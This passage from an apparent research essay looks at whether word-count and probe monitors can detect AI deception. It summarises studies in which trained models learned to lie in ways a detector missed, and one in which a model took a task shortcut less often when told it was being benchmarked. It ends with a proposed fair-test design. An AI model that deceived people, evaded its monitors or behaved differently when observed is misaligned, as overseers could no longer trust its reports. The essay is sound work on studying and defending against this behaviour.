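Google's penalty was an accident, but a developer might deliberately use a detector in training to try to make a model more honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines when this works. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 invented exchanges in which the model had the facts in front of it. In one, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asked whether anything unusual had happened. The honest answer described the incident, and the deceptive one denied it.

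Their detector was an activation probe rather than a word count. They scored a truthful answer at 1 point, a lie that the detector missed at 2, and a lie that it caught at −1. These scores simulate human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless a detector flags it. The researchers then trained small Llama models on preferences based on the scores. Three conditions affected the results.

| Condition | Favoured honesty | Favoured evasion |
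|---|---|---|
| Share of lies the detector caught | Above about 90% | Below about 70% |
| What the model learned from | Fixed pairs of answers | Its own attempts |
| Penalty for departing from an honest reference model | Strong | Weak |

Among models that learned from their own attempts, one trained with a detector that caught 95 percent of lies ended up lying in 8 percent of its answers, while another, whose detector caught 57 percent, lied in 93 percent. A model that learned from fixed pairs, with a detector that caught 82 percent, lied in 15 percent.

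The deceptive models must have learned which lies the detector would miss. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average, which beats the 1 point for honesty only if t is below one third. Yet the models became deceptive even when the detector caught well over half of all lies. They could learn which lies would get through because they learned from their own attempts, trying several answers to a question and finding out which scored best.

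When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies and the penalty for departing from the reference model was weak, roughly 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. As the penalty increased, the rate of lying fell towards zero.

With the weakest penalty, the model's style also changed obviously. Every answer followed the same template, which opened with a note of caution and a vague reference to initial reports. The model had learned to evade a probe by writing this way, but a count of hedges would probably have flagged the answers. At the default setting, its answers were varied and fluent, and the same count might have found nothing.

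Evasion was also incomplete, because many of the lies scored just low enough to avoid the alarm but still much higher than honest answers. An operator who recorded the scores, and not just the alarms, could have seen them bunching under the threshold. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a separate monitor, kept out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the training monitor.

These results come from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers are unsure whether they apply to much larger models. They are still discouraging for anyone who wants to train a model against a word count. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the word classifiers for sycophancy would catch an estimated 18 to 63 percent of sycophantic cases. If the same pattern held, training against classifiers with detection rates this low would produce a model that evades the monitor.

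### Do small words escape a model's control?

One argument for monitoring function words is that nobody trains models to change them. Google's penalty discouraged talk of cheating, but no rater marks an answer down for how it uses "a" or "the". So if a model's stance affects its function words, the effect might survive training that removes more obvious signs.

Direct incentives to use a particular word more or less often are rare, but training can change a word's frequency indirectly. Suppose a model writes half of its replies warmly, with "we" making up 3 percent of the words, and half tersely, with "we" making up 1 percent. Raters prefer the warm replies, and after training the model writes 80 percent of its replies that way. The overall rate of "we" rises from 2.0 to 2.6 percent, although no rater was thinking about pronouns. Something like this may explain why the "responsible" style,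 which is full of "we" and "please", changed so much between versions of Claude Sonnet.

Researchers may soon be able to measure such side effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Researchers could treat the rate of "I" as the trait and check whether it changes because raters like "I" or because "I" tends to appear with something else they like.

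A direct incentive may also appear once an operator starts using the count. Cundy and Gleave point out that showing an alarm to the people who rate a model's answers has the same effect as building the detector into training. A developer could create a weaker version of this pressure by discarding flagged runs from the training data, or by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that set off the fewest alarms.

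The other reason to trust function words in human writing is that people can hardly control them. This may not apply to a model, which produces its pronouns by the same process as its nouns. For example, an operator can remove most uses of "I" by telling an agent to avoid the first person.

Finer control of style may be harder for models. In the paraphrasing study, people shifted the share of words about thinking one way to make a statement seem true and the other way to make it seem false. Llama shifted it the same way for both goals. It also made only 4.2 percent of truths look like lies, while people managed 52.2 percent. This suggests that Llama either understood these cues poorly or couldn't control them well. But this is little help to a monitor, because Llama's shift was in the direction that theories of deception associate with truth.

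Function words are probably a slightly more reliable signal than words such as "hack", but only because few developers have had a reason to change them. Nobody appears to have compared how reliable the two kinds of word remain after the same rewriting or retraining.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

To test how rewriting or a change of persona affects style signals, researchers should keep the facts and the agent's actions the same and change only the wording. They should include every message, not just those the monitor classified confidently, so that regression to the mean isn't mistaken for an effect of rewriting. They also need to rewrite both honest and deceptive messages, since a monitor can fail by missing deceptive messages or flagging honest ones.

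The agent's belief about whether it is being tested also needs to stay the same. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 percent to 53. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and it covers a single task. Still, if researchers told an agent about the monitor in only one condition, a drop in alarms might mean that the agent behaved better, not that it hid anything.

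Training changes behaviour as well as wording, so researchers can't hold behaviour fixed in that part of the test and would have to measure it separately, from the agent's commands and their results. They would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the alarm score affecting the reward for some copies but not others. Google's comparison run served this purpose.

For each condition, they should report:

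- the share of harmful and harmless runs flagged at the original threshold, which is what an operator who changed nothing would experience
- the share of harmful runs caught after resetting the threshold to the original false-alarm rate, which separates a general shift in style from a real loss of signal
- the same two results for a second monitor that had no role in the training.

To test the claim about function words, researchers would also score every run with two classifiers, one based only on function words and the other only on content words, and compare how much accuracy each loses under each kind of rewriting or retraining. Function words might start as the weaker signal and still lose less accuracy. Researchers would need about 390 harmful runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the share of harmful runs caught from 60 to 50 percent. They would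 need fewer if they rewrote the same messages for every condition.
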